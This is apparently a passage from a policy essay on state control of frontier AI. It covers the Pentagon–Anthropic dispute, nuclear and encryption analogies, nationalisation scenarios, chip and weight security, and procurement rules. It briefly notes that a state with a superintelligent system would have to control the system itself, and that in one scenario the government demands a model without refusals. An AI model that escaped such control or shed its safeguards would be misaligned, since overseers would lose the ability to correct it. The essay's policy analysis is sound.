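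The remaining reason concerns who may decide on the use of force. Ben Thompson made the argument most bluntly in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, published in March during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Amodei had said that selling advanced chips to China was a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson takes the comparison literally and argues that no government would let a private company own nuclear weapons and dictate terms to the armed forces. If AI is that powerful, he concludes, Anthropic must either accept a subordinate position or expect the state to destroy it or remove Amodei. Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026) calls it ironic that the AI companies themselves spent years making the nuclear comparison.

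Thompson concedes that today's models do not rival the US military, so his argument is about where the technology is heading. Scaffolding matters to that argument because a company with an excellent model has no missiles, bases or soldiers. If a model still needs all of those, the company is a supplier that can refuse to supply, which is far from being a competing army. The argument would also justify more than the Pentagon has done. If frontier AI were comparable to a nuclear weapon, the government would have reason to take control of every leading laboratory, not only the one with which it had a contract dispute.

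The democratic question does not depend on comparing AI to a weapon, since it would arise with any supplier that an armed force cannot easily replace. Thompson objects that nobody elected Amodei. Dean Ball, whom Smith quotes, agrees that the military probably should not accept such policy limits in a contract, but thinks it should then have cancelled the contract. Ball sees threatening to ruin a company for refusing terms as an attack on private property itself. Robert Wiblin adds that people may judge the result of a decision as well as the process behind it, so a person can want elected officials to decide and still think they decided badly.

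Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, propose a more practical approach. If the public finds mass surveillance or autonomous warfare unacceptable, Congress should restrict the military directly. If people dislike the pressure the government put on a supplier, Congress should strengthen the legal protections around procurement. This seems the best answer to the question about force because it doesn't depend on how powerful the models turn out to be, though it does depend on Congress acting in time.

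### Limits of the nuclear comparison

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology, which can also both serve a country's economy and cause mass destruction. They reject the comparison with electricity because it leaves out the danger. In their analogy, advanced chips are the equivalent of uranium, a scarce input that governments can track.

An essay from the Modern War Institute on superintelligence and nuclear deterrence lists several ways the two technologies differ. The first Soviet nuclear test left radioactive traces that American and British aircraft collected, and even then some senior US officials did not believe the result. Training a superintelligent model would leave no trace as clear, and the country's own scientists might take a while to realise what they had. The bomb's effects were also immediate, whereas even a very powerful AI might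 need years of other changes before it altered the balance of power. States built the first bombs in isolation, while private companies lead in AI and some of them publish their models. A bomb also has no goals of its own, so nuclear security is largely a matter of controlling people, whereas a state with a superintelligent system would have to control the system too.

Another difference is that software is easy to copy. A country that gives away enriched uranium has less of it, but a thief can make many copies of a model without removing the original. In this respect, encryption may be a closer precedent. Governments largely controlled advanced cryptography until the late 1970s, when academic researchers published powerful methods of their own. Computers then became cheap enough for anybody to use these methods, and by about 2000 the US government had given up most of its attempts to stop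 them from spreading. The spread of encryption did limited harm because encryption mainly protects people, but failing to contain a tool for attack could do much more.

The nuclear analogy is still useful for thinking about deterrence and the theft of model weights, so the writer M.G. Siegler may go too far in suggesting that it is time to drop it altogether. But it is a poor guide to how much of the industry a state has to own, because the answer for bombs depended on a bomb being dangerous as soon as it was built.

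### A national project

Aschenbrenner's proposal remains the most far-reaching one that people seriously discuss. If a single model could supply its own scaffolding and do a century's research in a decade, guarding only the last few steps would be pointless, and the state would have strong reasons to protect the whole effort. The usual objection is that state control might ruin the research it was meant to protect.

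*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier laboratory, describes an invented scenario that starts from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The government first wins access to an existing model, which newer ones overtake within a few months. It then demands a version without refusals. The staff produce one, but take twice as long as normal, and a few senior researchers leave. Investors begin to worry about political risk, the company struggles to pay for computing power it has already ordered, and the government has to rescue it. By the end, the state controls a laboratory that is no longer at the frontier.

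The mechanism is believable because so much of a laboratory's skill belongs to people who can easily work elsewhere. Meta hired leading researchers at enormous cost and, by jhallard's account, still did not catch up. But in the scenario, only one company is under pressure, and its competitors can still hire its staff. Aschenbrenner expects the leading laboratories to merge, which would leave researchers fewer places to go. Many might also join willingly in an emergency, as physicists did in the 1940s. The objection is therefore stronger against seizing one reluctant company than against a joint effort.

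Scaffolding complicates this argument. jhallard accepts that a model somewhat behind the frontier is good enough for many military uses. For those uses, the damage from nationalisation would matter less, but there would also be less reason to nationalise. A state would most want control for uses where the newest model matters most, such as hacking, but a slower laboratory would also do the most harm there.

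State control also faces legal and historical objections. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to make AI companies hand over half their stock would probably violate the Constitution's ban on taking private property without just compensation. The government could avoid that problem by paying for the stock, but the cost would be huge. A 2024 opinion piece summarised by OODA Loop points to the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the wartime nuclear plants and laboratories in 1946 and put weapons ahead of electricity. The piece suggests that other priorities could have made power almost free, which seems far too optimistic. But it is reasonable to think that a state project will tend to serve the state's own needs first.

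Some people want nationalisation for reasons unrelated to war. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes that the government take over the two companies and return them to their original purposes if investors lose faith in them. This proposal does not depend on whether models need military scaffolding.

### Security for chips and weights

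Hendrycks and colleagues propose controlling the inputs to AI without taking over the companies. Governments would track advanced chips through shipment and inventory records, and perhaps through a feature on each chip that reports its location. Laboratories would protect their weights from theft, including by their own staff, and build safeguards that detect and block malicious use. The United States would make more of its own chips, so that a crisis over Taiwan could not cut off the supply.

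They aim these controls mainly at terrorists and other rogue actors. For rival great powers they rely on deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that tried to monopolise superintelligence would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project, with anything from a hidden cyberattack to a missile strike on a data centre. On this view, the kind of national project Aschenbrenner predicts would be an obvious target. But deterrence requires each side to notice when the other is getting close, which is difficult without an equivalent of the paper filters.

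The plan fits the engineer's reply to Tabarrok, because it guards chips and weights, which are more excludable than harnesses. It also covers misuse by small groups, which Tabarrok's approach does not. It is weak against open-weight models, since protecting one model's weights achieves little once somebody has published another model that is nearly as good. Thompson warns that if China cannot buy advanced chips, it loses less by destroying the Taiwanese factories that make them, and that if AI really is as important as nuclear weapons, China might prefer that nobody had it. This is a reason to be careful about how complete a chip embargo should be, although China would also have to weigh the enormous losses a war would bring.

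### Ordinary procurement with some rules

Tabarrok prefers that the state buy models and build the secret parts itself. The main advantage of this approach is that companies keep competing. In *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, Johansen and Kruck (2025) explain why governments find it hard to limit themselves to this. A state wants private experts to be as capable as possible, but it also wants to keep them from doing poor work for it or developing and selling things it dislikes. Stricter control tends to make the experts less useful, so a government cannot maximize both competence and control.

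They expect the choice to depend on two pressures. Fast technological change pushes a government towards voluntary guidelines, because officials cannot keep up with the companies. Strong competition with other states pushes it towards building its own capacity. When both pressures are strong, as they are now, they predict that companies will stay private but face binding rules, with monitoring and penalties. They base this on the history of US policy towards autonomous weapons, in which the government tried four approaches and was never satisfied for long. One country's record is weak evidence for a general theory, but it makes a permanent settlement at either extreme look unlikely.

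Procurement works best for uses where secret context and integration matter most, such as planning and targeting. It gives the government no control over models that the military doesn't buy, so it cannot deal with misuse by small groups or accidents inside a laboratory. Those risks require rules that apply to every developer of sufficiently capable models, such as safety tests before release and protection for the weights. A government could impose such rules and still buy its military models on the open market.
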